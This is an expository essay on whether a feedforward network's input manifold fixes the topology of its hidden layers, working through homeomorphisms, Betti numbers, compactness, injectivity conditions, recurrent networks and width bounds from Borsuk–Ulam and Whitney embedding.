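# Does the topology of a feedforward network's inputs constrain the topology of its hidden representations?

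## Networks as maps of shapes: the background

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another in several stages. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the output a score for each thing the picture could show. The stages in between are the hidden layers, and each computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, from the list before it. Topology is the study of the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching. It applies to networks when we consider all the inputs together as a shape. If the inputs form a circle, for example, the activation vectors at a hidden layer form an image of that circle, which may no longer be a circle itself.

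### Layers and activation functions

Each layer combines two operations. An affine map multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix W of weights and adds a fixed vector b, which gives Wx + b. An activation function σ then acts on every coordinate separately. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, write the whole network as

F = A_L ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ A_1, with A_i(x) = W_i x + b_i,

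where ∘ means "applied after", so A_1 acts first. The number of coordinates in a layer's vector is the layer's width. Cutting the chain after any one of the activations leaves a map φ from inputs to that hidden layer, and the set of all vectors that φ produces is the hidden representation. Training changes the weights W_i and the shifts b_i but leaves σ alone.

An affine map keeps straight lines straight. It can rotate, stretch, shear and shift space, and if its matrix lacks full rank, it can also flatten space into fewer dimensions. A chain of affine maps is also affine, so all the bending in a network comes from σ, and the choice of σ matters a good deal for the topology of the hidden representations.

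The older choice is tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). Its graph is an S-shaped curve that climbs from just above −1 on the far left, through 0, to just below 1 on the far right. The curve is always rising, so different inputs always give different outputs. The graph of the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), is flat at height 0 for negative x and rises at 45 degrees for positive x, so ReLU sends every negative input to 0.

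GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It is essentially a ReLU with the corner smoothed, and the two nearly agree far from zero. But as x increases, GELU falls from just below zero to a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75, then rises. It is therefore not one-to-one either; for example, −1 and roughly −0.54 both give about −0.159. Its slope stays between about −0.128 and 1.128, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026).

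### Why inputs may lie on a manifold

A greyscale picture of 64 × 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a single point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static. If a picture shows a heart and the heart slowly rotates, the point moves along a curve and returns to where it started after a full turn. The pictures form a closed loop, which is topologically a circle however contorted its path.

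Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, work with image families of this kind. One is dSprites, a collection of pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts in which the object also varies in size and in horizontal and vertical position. Size and the two position coordinates each vary over an interval, while the angle wraps around, so Koulakis and Seibold model the pictures of one object as [0,1]³ × S¹, the product of three intervals and a circle.

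The general word for such a set is manifold. Around each of its points, a manifold looks like a patch of ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension m (or like half a patch, if the manifold has an edge and the point lies on it). A curve has m = 1 and a surface m = 2; one object in dSprites has m = 4. The manifold on which a network's inputs lie is the input manifold, M. Its dimension m is a different number from the count d of coordinates in each input, a point that Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) stress in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*. Their example is an angle θ that enters a network as

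(cos θ, sin θ), with 0 ≤ θ < 2π.

Here d = 2 but m = 1, and M is the unit circle. The topology of the inputs depends on how they are encoded. If the input were θ itself, 359 degrees and 1 degree would sit at opposite ends of an interval, and the loop would be cut open before the network processed it.

Two angles, say those of the two joints of a robot arm, need four coordinates:

(cos θ1, sin θ1, cos θ2, sin θ2).

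This set is the flat torus. It has the same topology as the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for the long way around and the other for the short way. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes it in networks that add two whole numbers modulo 59, as one adds hours on a clock. The networks' learned codes place each number at an angle on a circle.

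All these examples use inputs built from known angles. According to the manifold hypothesis, images, text and other high-dimensional data also lie on or near manifolds of much lower dimension. Christopher Olah's blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) gives a simple reason to believe this for images: moving an object, enlarging it or changing the light traces a continuous curve through image space. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, recall further evidence, a famous early finding from computer vision that small patches of natural images lie on a manifold with the topology of a Klein bottle, a closed surface that cannot fit into three dimensions without passing through itself.

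Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe the validity of the manifold hypothesis as still debated. They cite evidence that common image collections look more like several disconnected manifolds, roughly one per class and not all of the same dimension. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine learning uses the word "manifold" loosely.

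For language, there is direct evidence against the manifold hypothesis. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vectors that four language models assign to their tokens, the word fragments that the models read. On an m-dimensional manifold, the number of sample points within distance r of a given point grows roughly like r to the power m, so a log-log plot of that number against r is roughly a straight line of slope m. They looked for tokens around which the slope changes by more than chance would explain, and found them in all four models (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B). The test assumes a limit on curvature, so a rejection can mean either that there is no manifold near that token or that the manifold bends very sharply there. Either way, we can safely assume that inputs form a circle when the experimenter constructed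 them that way, but otherwise we need to check.

### Continuous maps, homeomorphisms and gluing

A map is continuous if we can make the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. Affine maps, tanh, ReLU and GELU are all continuous, so every network of the kind defined above is continuous too and never tears its input manifold.

Some continuous maps can run a curve through every point of a square, but a network layer cannot, because it is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor. Schulte and Rügamer prove that Lipschitz maps cannot raise dimension. A network can therefore shrink a loop of inputs to a point, but it cannot turn the loop into a surface.

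A map is injective on M if it sends no two different points of M to the same point. A homeomorphism is a continuous injective map onto its image whose inverse is also continuous, and two sets related by a homeomorphism have the same topology. The raw angle shows why the inverse must be continuous. The map that sends θ in the half-open interval [0, 2π) to (cos θ, sin θ) is continuous and injective, and it covers the circle. Its inverse is not continuous, because it sends neighbouring points on either side of (1, 0) to opposite ends of the interval. The map is therefore not a homeomorphism, and the interval and the circle have different topologies.

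When a map is not injective, the useful object is the quotient, which is the space one gets from M by treating all points with the same activation vector as one point. Informally, the map glues those points together. A few cases on the circle show how much depends on which points meet:

- Keeping only the first coordinate, (cos θ, sin θ) ↦ cos θ, glues each angle to its mirror image. The circle folds flat into an interval and the loop is gone.
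- Gluing just one pair of opposite points, and nothing else, pinches the circle into a figure-eight, which has two loops where there was one.
- Doubling the angle, (cos θ, sin θ) ↦ (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), glues every point to the one opposite. The result is a circle again, covered twice.

The angle-doubling map sends each pair of opposite points on a circle to a single point, yet its image is also a circle, so the topology is unchanged. The same merging happens when a rotating ellipse is represented by its picture, because the ellipse looks identical after half a turn.

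For the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that adding the coordinates of its two circles, (x1, x2, x3, x4) ↦ (x1 + x3, x2 + x4), projects it onto a filled disc. Swapping θ1 and θ2 leaves the sum unchanged, so the map sends (θ1, θ2) and (θ2, θ1) to the same point. It also sends every pair of opposite angles to the centre of the disc.

### Betti numbers

Betti numbers provide a way to count loops, which is needed to establish that a loop has disappeared. β0 counts the connected pieces of a space, β1 its independent loops and β2 the voids it encloses. Formally, βk is the rank of the k-th homology group, which is the number of independent k-dimensional cycles that do not bound anything in the space. A circle drawn on a disc does not count, because it bounds the part of the disc inside it.

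| Shape | Dimension | (β0, β1, β2) | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | one piece, no holes |
| Disc (filled) | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | one piece, no holes |
| Circle | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | one loop |
| Figure-eight | 1 | (1, 2, 0) | two loops that share a point |
| Sphere (hollow) | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | every loop shrinks to a point; one void inside |
| Torus (hollow) | 2 | (1, 2, 1) | one loop each way around; one void inside |

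The figure-eight is the only entry that is not a manifold. Four strands meet at its crossing point, so no neighbourhood of that point looks like a piece of a line. Gluing can easily turn a manifold into a non-manifold.

Homeomorphic spaces have equal Betti numbers, so two spaces that differ in any Betti number have different topologies. Equal Betti numbers, however, don't prove that two spaces are homeomorphic. The interval and the disc in the top two rows have the same numbers, but removing a point from the middle of the interval splits it into two pieces, while removing a point from the disc leaves it in one piece, so they are not homeomorphic. A circle and a solid doughnut also share their numbers, (1, 1, 0), without being homeomorphic.

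The Klein bottle is worse. Homology with rational coefficients gives it (1, 1, 0), the numbers of a circle. Homology in arithmetic modulo 2, the default in much software, gives (1, 2, 1), the numbers of a torus. (The six shapes in the table come out the same under both conventions.)

Naitzat and colleagues use "topology" to mean Betti numbers throughout. If these numbers change between two layers, the topology has changed, but it can also change while the numbers stay the same. The numbers reported in experiments are also estimates, because only finitely many sample points are available. Researchers compute these estimates with persistent homology, a method that tracks holes across a range of distance scales.

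### Topology, geometry and position in space

Topology is easy to confuse with geometry, which covers a shape's lengths, areas and curvature. Stretching a circle into a long ellipse changes its geometry but not its topology. The flat torus and the surface of a doughnut are homeomorphic, but their geometries differ, because a patch of the flat torus can be laid flat on a tabletop without distortion and a patch of the doughnut's surface cannot.

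Koulakis and Seibold measure several geometric quantities, including the reach, which is the largest distance such that every point within that distance of the manifold has a single nearest point on it. As two opposite sides of a circle are pinched together, its reach falls towards zero, but its Betti numbers stay at (1, 1, 0) until the sides touch, when they change to those of a figure-eight. In practice, noise could easily make a measurement show a figure-eight before the sides touch.

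The other property is how a shape sits in the surrounding space. Ren and Lim call Betti numbers intrinsic and linking extrinsic. Their standard example is the Hopf link, two interlocked rings with coordinates (cos t, sin t, 0) and (1 + cos s, 0, sin s). The second ring passes through the centre of the first, at s = π, and returns outside it. Two rings lying apart on a table have the same topology as this pair, since both are two circles with Betti numbers (2, 2, 0). But nobody can pull the Hopf link apart in three dimensions without cutting a ring, and an integer called the linking number records this difference.

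A knotted loop of string is also homeomorphic to an unknotted one, and any knot can be untied in four dimensions. So a network can preserve the topology of its inputs while changing how they are linked or knotted, provided its layers have enough dimensions.

Pellegrino and Chadwick trained a network with three hidden tanh units to tell the upper half of a circle from the lower half. They concluded that the topology of the inputs strongly constrains the topology of the hidden layer, leaving the geometry to reflect the computation. Naitzat and colleagues, however, concluded from more than 10,000 experiments on classifiers that networks work by changing topology. Both groups study continuous maps made of the same kinds of layer. Under what conditions does a hidden representation inherit the topology of its inputs, and what can one infer about what the network has learned when it does or doesn't?

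## The argument that hidden layers inherit the topology of their inputs

The view that inputs constrain the topology of a hidden layer rests on a short argument with three premises:

1. The inputs form a manifold M.
2. The map φ from the inputs to the hidden layer is continuous.
3. φ is injective on M.

The conclusion is that the hidden representation φ(M) is homeomorphic to M. A circle of inputs would then give a closed loop of activation vectors, and a torus would give a torus, whatever the network computes. But a homeomorphism also needs a continuous inverse, which the premises don't include. We can fix this either by using only layers with continuous inverses or by making a slightly stronger assumption about M.

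### Layers with an explicit inverse

Olah's proof in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* covers layers of the form tanh(Wx + b) with N inputs, N outputs and a matrix W whose determinant is not zero. Multiplication by W is continuous, and so is multiplication by W⁻¹, which undoes it. Subtracting b undoes the shift. The function tanh is continuous, and so is its inverse, artanh(z) = ½ ln((1 + z)/(1 − z)). So we can recover the input x from the activation vector z by

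x = W⁻¹(artanh(z) − b),

and the layer is a homeomorphism. A chain of homeomorphisms is a homeomorphism, so the result holds for any number of such layers.

Olah adds that one must be careful about domain and range. Since tanh never reaches −1 or 1, the layer maps N-dimensional space onto an open cube with sides from −1 to 1, not the whole space. This does not affect the topology of the hidden representation, because the image of M lies inside the cube. Ren and Lim get a similar result without writing down an inverse. They use invariance of domain, the theorem that a continuous injective map from an open region of d-dimensional space into d-dimensional space has a continuous inverse on its image. Any continuous injective network of constant width d is therefore a homeomorphism onto its image.

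Real networks change width from layer to layer. Pellegrino and Chadwick allow for this in Proposition S7.1, in the supplement to their NeurIPS 2025 paper. They write ψ for the embedding that places M in the input space (for the circle, ψ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)) and φ_k for the map from the input space to hidden layer k. If φ_k is a homeomorphism, the proposition concludes, then the activations z_k = φ_k(x) also lie on M, only placed differently in space. We have to read "homeomorphism" as "homeomorphism onto its image", since spaces of different dimension are never homeomorphic. On that reading the proposition follows almost directly from the definition, and the useful part is the list of conditions that Pellegrino and Chadwick give for φ_k to qualify:

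- Every weight matrix has full rank.
- The network has no bottleneck layer.
- The activation function has a continuous inverse. This is true of tanh, of softplus (ln(1 + eˣ)) and of leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor. It is not true of ReLU or GELU, since neither is one-to-one.

These conditions work when a layer widens because W can still have a left inverse. If W has more rows than columns and its rank equals the number of columns, then W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ satisfies W⁺W = I, and we recover the input as x = W⁺(σ⁻¹(z) − b). This is Olah's formula with W⁺ in place of W⁻¹. In the half-circle classifier that Pellegrino and Chadwick trained, W is a 3 × 2 matrix, so (given full rank) the circle becomes a closed curve in the cube of the three hidden units. The output layer's 1 × 3 matrix can also have full rank, but it maps three dimensions to one, and the output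 runs back and forth over an interval. Every output strictly between the lowest and the highest comes from at least two angles, so this network can keep the loop in its hidden layer and lose it in its output.

If "bottleneck" means a layer narrower than the input, a network without bottlenecks can still map different inputs to the same point. Let the input be a single number x, let two hidden units compute tanh 2x and tanh x, and let the next layer subtract the second value from the first and apply tanh again. No layer is narrower than the input, and both weight matrices have full rank. Yet the difference tanh 2x − tanh x is 0 at x = 0, rises to about 0.30 near x = 0.53 and then falls back towards 0, so the second layer folds the positive half of the line. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, avoid this problem by requiring hidden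 widths that start no smaller than the input and never decrease. If the weight matrices also have full rank and the activation is continuous and injective, the map to each hidden layer is an embedding.

That version is correct but stricter than necessary. If the last layer of the example adds its two inputs instead of subtracting them, the output tanh 2x + tanh x always increases with x, so the map is injective even though the width drops from 2 to 1. *Moonshine* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for mathematical research, gives an exact criterion for networks that go from n numbers to n + 1 and back to n. The hidden values form an n-dimensional surface inside an (n + 1)-dimensional cube, and the second matrix flattens that cube along one direction. The map is injective exactly when no line in that direction meets the surface twice. The paper uses this criterion to prove that such a network,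 with sigmoid units and full-rank matrices, is injective whenever the determinant of its Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) is positive everywhere. The derivative is always positive in the addition example but changes sign near x = 0.53 in the subtraction example.

### What compactness adds

All these conditions concern the whole input space, but the conclusion only concerns M. A layer can merge points across most of its input space and still keep the points of M distinct. For example, ReLU(x + b) with b = (2, 2) collapses large regions of the plane, but it only shifts the unit circle, because both coordinates of x + b are positive there. Similarly, a matrix that sets the third coordinate of a three-dimensional input to zero lacks full rank, but it keeps the points of a circle distinct if the circle lies in the plane of the first two coordinates.

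So we want a condition on M alone, and compactness is enough. A set in Euclidean space is compact if it is closed and bounded. Equivalently, every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. Circles, spheres, tori and closed intervals are compact, but half-open intervals and the whole plane are not.

**Lemma.** If M is compact and φ is continuous and injective on M, then φ is a homeomorphism from M onto φ(M).

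*Proof.* Suppose the inverse is not continuous. Then M contains a point x and a sequence x₁, x₂, … such that φ(xᵢ) converges to φ(x) while every xᵢ stays at least some fixed distance from x. Because M is compact, some subsequence converges to a point y of M, and y is not x. Because φ is continuous, φ(xᵢ) converges to φ(y) along that subsequence. But it also converges to φ(x), so φ(y) = φ(x), which contradicts injectivity. ∎

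The lemma is standard, and the topology wiki Topospaces gives the version for abstract spaces in *Injection from compact to Hausdorff implies embedding*. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) applies it to ReLU networks, showing that such a network, restricted to a compact manifold, is a homeomorphism onto its image exactly when it is injective there. Proposition S7.1's conditions exclude ReLU altogether, but by Beshkov's theorem a ReLU layer can still inherit the topology of M if it is injective on M. The lemma also holds when M is any compact set, not just a manifold.

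Compactness itself we cannot drop. The map that wraps the half-open interval [0, 2π) onto the circle fails for want of it: angles just below 2π have no limit in the interval, though their images approach the image of 0. A small network can do the same thing. Feed a number t from [0, 3) to three ReLU units that compute t, ReLU(t − 1) and ReLU(t − 2), and let the next layer combine them into

(t − 2 ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2), ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2)).

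As t increases, this point travels from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (0, 1), then back towards (0, 0). It traces the outline of a triangle without visiting any point twice. The outline is topologically a circle, so the hidden representation has a loop that the inputs lack. If we add the endpoint t = 3, the input set becomes compact, but 0 and 3 then share an activation vector, so the map is no longer injective.

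By Topospaces' *Surjection from compact to Hausdorff implies quotient*, if φ is continuous and M is compact, the hidden representation is homeomorphic to M with any points that φ maps to the same place glued together. If φ is injective, no points are glued, so the representation has the topology of M. It can also have that topology when φ is not injective, as when doubling the angle wraps a circle twice around another circle.

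### Do the inputs form a manifold?

If the inputs form finitely many compact pieces and φ is injective on all of them together, the pieces stay separate and each keeps its topology. Injectivity is uninformative, though, when the inputs are isolated points. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different activation vectors at the last token, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. Every injective map on a finite set of points is a homeomorphism onto its image, and such a set has no loops to preserve. Any circle that researchers see in such a model comes from how the points are arranged at some distance scale, which injectivity alone does not control.

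Even in a constructed experiment, the topology of the inputs depends on which inputs are counted. During training, Pellegrino and Chadwick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate of the points on their circle, which has radius 1. The possible training inputs therefore fill the whole plane, which has no holes. The loop in the hidden layer is the image of the circle without noise.

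### Is the network continuous?

The layers in the previous section are continuous, but some common additions to a network are not. A mixture-of-experts layer with hard routing scores several sub-networks for each input and sends the input only to the highest-scoring one. Suppose one sub-network handles the upper half of a circle and another the lower half, and the two add very different constants to their outputs. The layer then maps the circle to two arcs far apart, and the Betti numbers change from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0).

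Quantisation, which rounds activations to a fixed set of levels, breaks both continuity and injectivity. It turns every connected set of inputs into a finite set of points, but the larger-scale shape often remains detectable. With levels 1/128 apart, for example, a circle of radius 0.5 in the activations of two hidden units becomes a ring of a few hundred points, and persistent homology would still find the loop at any distance scale somewhat larger than the spacing. Since all computers round numbers to some extent, exact statements about topology apply only to the ideal function that the hardware approximates.

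Continuity without injectivity still guarantees something. If M is connected, then φ(M) is connected, because any way of splitting φ(M) into two separate parts would also split M. The number of connected pieces can therefore fall but never rise, which is a useful check: if a connected set of inputs gives truly separate clusters in a hidden layer, some component is not continuous. (A steep but continuous layer can produce clusters joined by thin bridges, and finite samples may easily miss the bridges.)

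Continuous maps can create or destroy holes. Flattening a circle into a line segment destroys its loop, and joining the two ends of an interval creates one. Shrinking the rim of a disc to a single point gives a sphere, which encloses a void that the disc did not have.

### Is the network injective on M?

Injectivity is the premise that ordinary networks most often violate, and some violate it by design. Many image networks apply the same filters at every position and then average each feature over all positions. Apart from edge effects and shifts by a fraction of a pixel, the resulting vector does not depend on where the object is. For the hearts in dSprites, this removes the two position coordinates from [0,1]³ × S¹ and leaves at most [0,1] × S¹, which represents size and angle. The dimension drops from 4 to 2, but both spaces have Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), so comparing Betti numbers alone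 would not reveal the change.

Symmetry can alter the Betti numbers too. Networks for unordered sets often encode each item separately and add up the encodings. If such a network receives two angles and encodes each as (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), the sum determines which two angles are present but not their order. The network therefore glues only (θ1, θ2) to (θ2, θ1). This turns the torus of input pairs into a Möbius band, whose edge consists of the pairs with θ1 = θ2. The Betti numbers fall from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 0). Later layers cannot undo this because the sum does not preserve the order.

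Normalisation is a milder case. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before rescaling, so it maps any two vectors that differ by the same constant in every coordinate to the same point. If it acted directly on pictures that differ only in overall brightness, it would collapse an interval of inputs to a point. Deeper in a network, its effect depends on whether the image of M contains such pairs.

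Training can also push a network towards gluing when the architecture does not. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, repeated the claim that hidden layers keep the topology of M "under weak constraints". They then trained a network with four tanh hidden units on a torus of two angles. The target was 1 if exactly one of the angles lay in its upper half-circle and 0 otherwise, so it depended only on the signs of sin θ1 and sin θ2. After training, the weights on cos θ1 and cos θ2 were close to zero. If they were exactly zero, the hidden layer would receive only (sin θ1, sin θ2), and the torus would fold onto a filled square with Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). With small nonzero weights and a full-rank matrix, it remains a torus, but a very flat one. Modest noise would hide the difference between this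 torus and the square, which is a problem for using the argument in practice.

### Why random weights have full rank

Random matrices almost always satisfy the full-rank condition. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) lacks full rank only if ad − bc = 0. Once we have drawn a, b and c, with a not zero, d would have to equal bc/a exactly, and the probability of drawing any single value from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian is 0.

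Yang and colleagues prove the general case. A matrix with m rows and n columns, with m ≤ n, lacks full rank only if all its m × m submatrices have determinant zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries and is not identically zero, so the matrices where it is zero form a set of measure zero, meaning the set has no volume in the space of all matrices. The weights don't need to be independent, as long as their joint distribution has a density.

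That settles the question at initialisation, but training might still move the weights into the bad set. Pellegrino and Chadwick assume that the rank does not change, and they note that low-rank weights are common in trained networks. Their extreme example is a network trained to output 0 for every input. Nikolaou and colleagues have a stronger argument for transformers. One step of gradient descent is a smooth function of the parameters and is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. After any finite number of steps, the parameters therefore still have a density, and they avoid any fixed set of measure zero with probability 1. The same reasoning probably shows that training does not reduce the rank of weight matrices in tanh networks, though one would have to check local invertibility separately for those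 networks. It does not apply to a matrix designed as the product of two narrow ones, which has low rank from the start.

However, the probability argument for rank does not extend to injectivity on a manifold. Suppose a single unit computes w · x on the unit circle, where w is a random vector. For any two angles fixed in advance, the probability that the unit gives them the same output is 0. Yet for every w, the unit gives the same output for each angle and its mirror image across the direction of w. The argument works for a finite set of prompts because it has finitely many pairs, and a union of finitely many events of probability 0 also has probability 0. This need not hold for a union over the uncountably many pairs of points on a circle.

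A full-rank matrix can also shrink some directions almost to nothing. The matrix with 1 and 0.000001 on its diagonal has full rank, and it turns a unit circle into an ellipse two millionths of a unit wide. Brandon and colleagues show how training can produce a similar imbalance. They analysed a linear network (one without activation functions) that learns whether both angles lie in their upper half-circles. In their derivation, the weights grow only along the direction of input space that reads out sin θ1 + sin θ2. The component of the weights perpendicular to that direction has zero gradient and keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights are small, the torus stays intact only because of this small component.

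### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has a state that changes over time as inputs arrive. Pellegrino and Chadwick extend their argument to systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t)), with x(0) = x₀,

where x is the state of n neurons and u is the input. The input manifold M is now a manifold of functions: each of its points is the entire time course of one input. For example, if every input is a constant angle, M is a circle. Their Theorem 3.1 places every state of the system in the set N = P(M × ℝ), where ℝ stands for time and P is a projection. As a corollary, N has dimension at most m + 1. A network of 100 neurons that receives one constant angle can thus visit only a two-dimensional set of states at most, out of the 100 dimensions available. If the starting state also varies over a manifold of dimension q, the bound becomes m + q + 1.

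The proof uses an enlarged state y = (x, t, κ), where t is time and κ gives the input's coordinates on M. This state obeys dy/dt = (f, 1, 0), because time advances at rate 1 and κ does not change. If f is smooth enough, the solution exists, is unique and depends smoothly on t and κ. Different pairs of input and time give different values of y, so the enlarged states form a copy of M × ℝ.

But x and y differ because y includes t and κ as coordinates, which P discards, and only x is available to the neurons. The proof of the supplement's stronger theorem establishes the topology of M × ℝ only for y, although the theorem is worded as if x itself had that topology. Pellegrino and Chadwick themselves note that what holds for x depends on P.

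P is never injective if we include t = 0. The state is then x₀ for every input, so P sends all of M to one point. If the inputs form a circle and time runs from 0 to T, M × time is a cylinder. Collapsing one end of the cylinder to a point gives a disc and removes the loop, even if P glues no other points together. In the three-neuron model of decision making, the inputs form an interval instead, so M × time is a strip. Collapsing one edge of the strip to a point gives a triangle, which has the same topology as the strip.

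Different inputs can also lead to the same state after time zero. A single neuron with dx/dt = −x + u, x(0) = 0 and a constant input u has the solution x(t) = u(1 − e⁻ᵗ). With u = 1 it reaches 0.5 at t ≈ 0.69, and with u = 2 it reaches 0.5 at t ≈ 0.29. If u ranges from 1 to 2, M × time is two-dimensional but the states fill only a line. So the theorem bounds the dimension of the states but does not determine their topology. Pellegrino and Chadwick predict a cylinder, with one dimension for time and one for angle, in a model of brain recordings from a person drawing lines outward from a centre. They consider only times after the movement begins, which removes the closed end, but trajectories could still cross later, so the cylinder is not guaranteed.

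For one task they do prove that the topology survives. A network receives two angles one after the other, waits, and then has to output both in order. Suppose two different pairs of angles led to the same state during the wait. The input from then on is the same in both cases, and the differential equation has only one solution for a given state and input, so the outputs would be identical. But a network that performs the task correctly gives different outputs for different pairs. The map from pairs of angles to states is therefore injective at every moment of the wait, and because the torus is compact, the states at that moment form a torus.

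This proof derives injectivity from what the network has learned to do; the architecture alone would not guarantee it. The proof also assumes that the network performs perfectly. If the outputs can be off by up to ε, two pairs of angles can share a state as long as their correct outputs are within 2ε of each other at every moment. A well-trained network may then map nearby pairs of angles to the same state, but it cannot do so for pairs from distant parts of the torus.

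## How wide a layer must be

If a layer has too few neurons, no choice of weights makes it injective on M. The simplest case is a circle of inputs and a layer with a single neuron. Let f(θ) be the neuron's activation at angle θ, and let g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + π) be the difference between its activations at opposite points. Adding π to θ swaps the two points, so g(θ + π) = −g(θ). Since g is continuous and takes both a value and its negative, it must equal 0 at some angle. There, the neuron gives two opposite points the same activation, and no later layer can separate them. The proof requires only that f be continuous, so it also applies when f is an entire deep network up to that neuron.

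The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to higher dimensions. The n-sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in n + 1 dimensions, so the circle is the 1-sphere and the surface of a ball is the 2-sphere. The theorem states that every continuous map from the n-sphere to n numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same output. Every layer therefore needs at least n + 1 neurons to keep all inputs on an n-sphere distinct. That many can be enough, since the sphere already lies in n + 1 dimensions.

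Other closed manifolds (compact ones without an edge) of dimension m also need at least m + 1 neurons. If m neurons were enough, φ(M) would be an open subset of m-dimensional space by invariance of domain. It would also be compact, and no non-empty subset of that space is both. This argument doesn't apply to an interval, because it has edges, and one neuron can represent it without gluing.

### What a narrow layer does to the inputs

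In *Autoencoding Dynamics*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) study autoencoders, networks that pass each input through a narrow layer of n neurons and are trained to reconstruct it. Suppose the inputs form an m-dimensional manifold M. If n is less than m, every patch of M, however small, contains a copy of the n-sphere, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem two opposite points on that copy produce the same activations in the narrow layer. The decoder then gives the same output for both, so it reconstructs at least one of them incorrectly. Every patch therefore contains an input whose reconstruction error is at least some positive amount, which depends on the patch but not on the weights.

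When n equals m and M is closed, the worst error still cannot fall below a fixed amount. For the unit circle and one neuron, that amount is 1, because some two opposite points share an activation. They are 2 apart, so any single reconstruction is at least 1 away from one of them. But Kvalheim and Sontag also prove that the reconstruction can be exact outside a set as small as we like. On the circle, the encoder can lay out all but a tiny arc along an interval. Because the encoder is continuous, its output has to run back across the whole interval within that arc.

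Trained networks do much the same. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) describes a five-layer autoencoder, with one neuron in its narrowest layer, that learned to reconstruct most of the unit circle but failed around one angle, where the loss was about a thousand times its typical value. The angle was arbitrary when the training points were evenly spaced, but when one region had fewer points, the failure occurred there. The average loss can therefore be low even though the narrow layer represents the circle as only an interval.

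### Enough neurons for almost every linear map

A layer with enough randomly weighted neurons is injective on a circle, though a single neuron is not. If M is a compact smooth manifold of dimension m, almost every linear map into 2m + 1 or more dimensions is injective on M. The exceptions have measure zero, so a matrix with independent Gaussian entries is injective on M with probability 1.

This is a form of Whitney's embedding theorem, and the proof uses chords, the segments that join two points of M. A linear map L sends x and y to the same point exactly when L(x − y) = 0, which means that L sends the direction of the chord from x to y to zero. Specifying a chord takes 2m numbers, m for each end, and specifying a direction takes d − 1 numbers if the inputs have d coordinates. When 2m < d − 1, the chord directions have measure zero among all directions, so projecting along a random direction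 is injective on M with probability 1. Each projection removes one dimension, and we can repeat the step until 2m + 1 dimensions remain.

A circle has dimension m = 1, so 2m + 1 is 3. A random projection of a tangled loop from ten dimensions into three keeps all its points distinct. A projection onto a plane will often make the loop cross itself, and tilting the plane slightly moves a crossing without removing it. Tasso (2025) notes in *Besicovitch-Federer projection theorem for measures* that the bound of 2m + 1 cannot be improved in general.

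The inputs need not be smooth. *Regularity of almost-surely injective projections in Euclidean spaces* (2023) credits Mañé with the version for generic projections and Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli with the version for almost every linear map. Both versions cover any compact set whose box-counting dimension D is less than half the number of neurons. D measures how quickly the number of balls needed to cover the set grows as the balls shrink. The pictures of hearts in dSprites, for example, vary in four ways. If their edges were smoothed so that each pixel's brightness changed at a bounded rate as the heart moved, D would be at most 4, and nine random tanh neurons would keep all the pictures distinct, even though each has 4,096 pixels. The "no bottleneck" condition of Pellegrino and Chadwick is therefore much stricter than necessary for inputs like these.

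If M is smooth, the result extends to deep tanh networks. A random layer of at least 2m + 1 tanh neurons maps M to another compact smooth manifold of dimension m, so we can apply the theorem again to the next random matrix. If every layer has at least 2m + 1 neurons, then with probability 1 every layer's representation of M at initialisation has the same topology as M.

A layer can keep points distinct but place them very close together, and extra width helps limit this. *Regularity of almost-surely injective projections in Euclidean spaces* cites a theorem of Hunt and Kaloshin about almost every projection to n dimensions. If two projected points are a small distance δ apart, the original points are at most a constant times δ^α apart, for any α below 1 − 2D/n. For D = 1 and n = 3, α has to be below 1/3, so (ignoring the constant) activation vectors 0.001 apart could come from inputs 0.1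 apart. With n = 30, the limit on α rises to about 0.93, and the distance between the inputs falls to about 0.0016. The guarantee is better on smooth manifolds, where a typical map into at least 2m + 1 dimensions shrinks no distance by more than some fixed factor, though that factor may be large.

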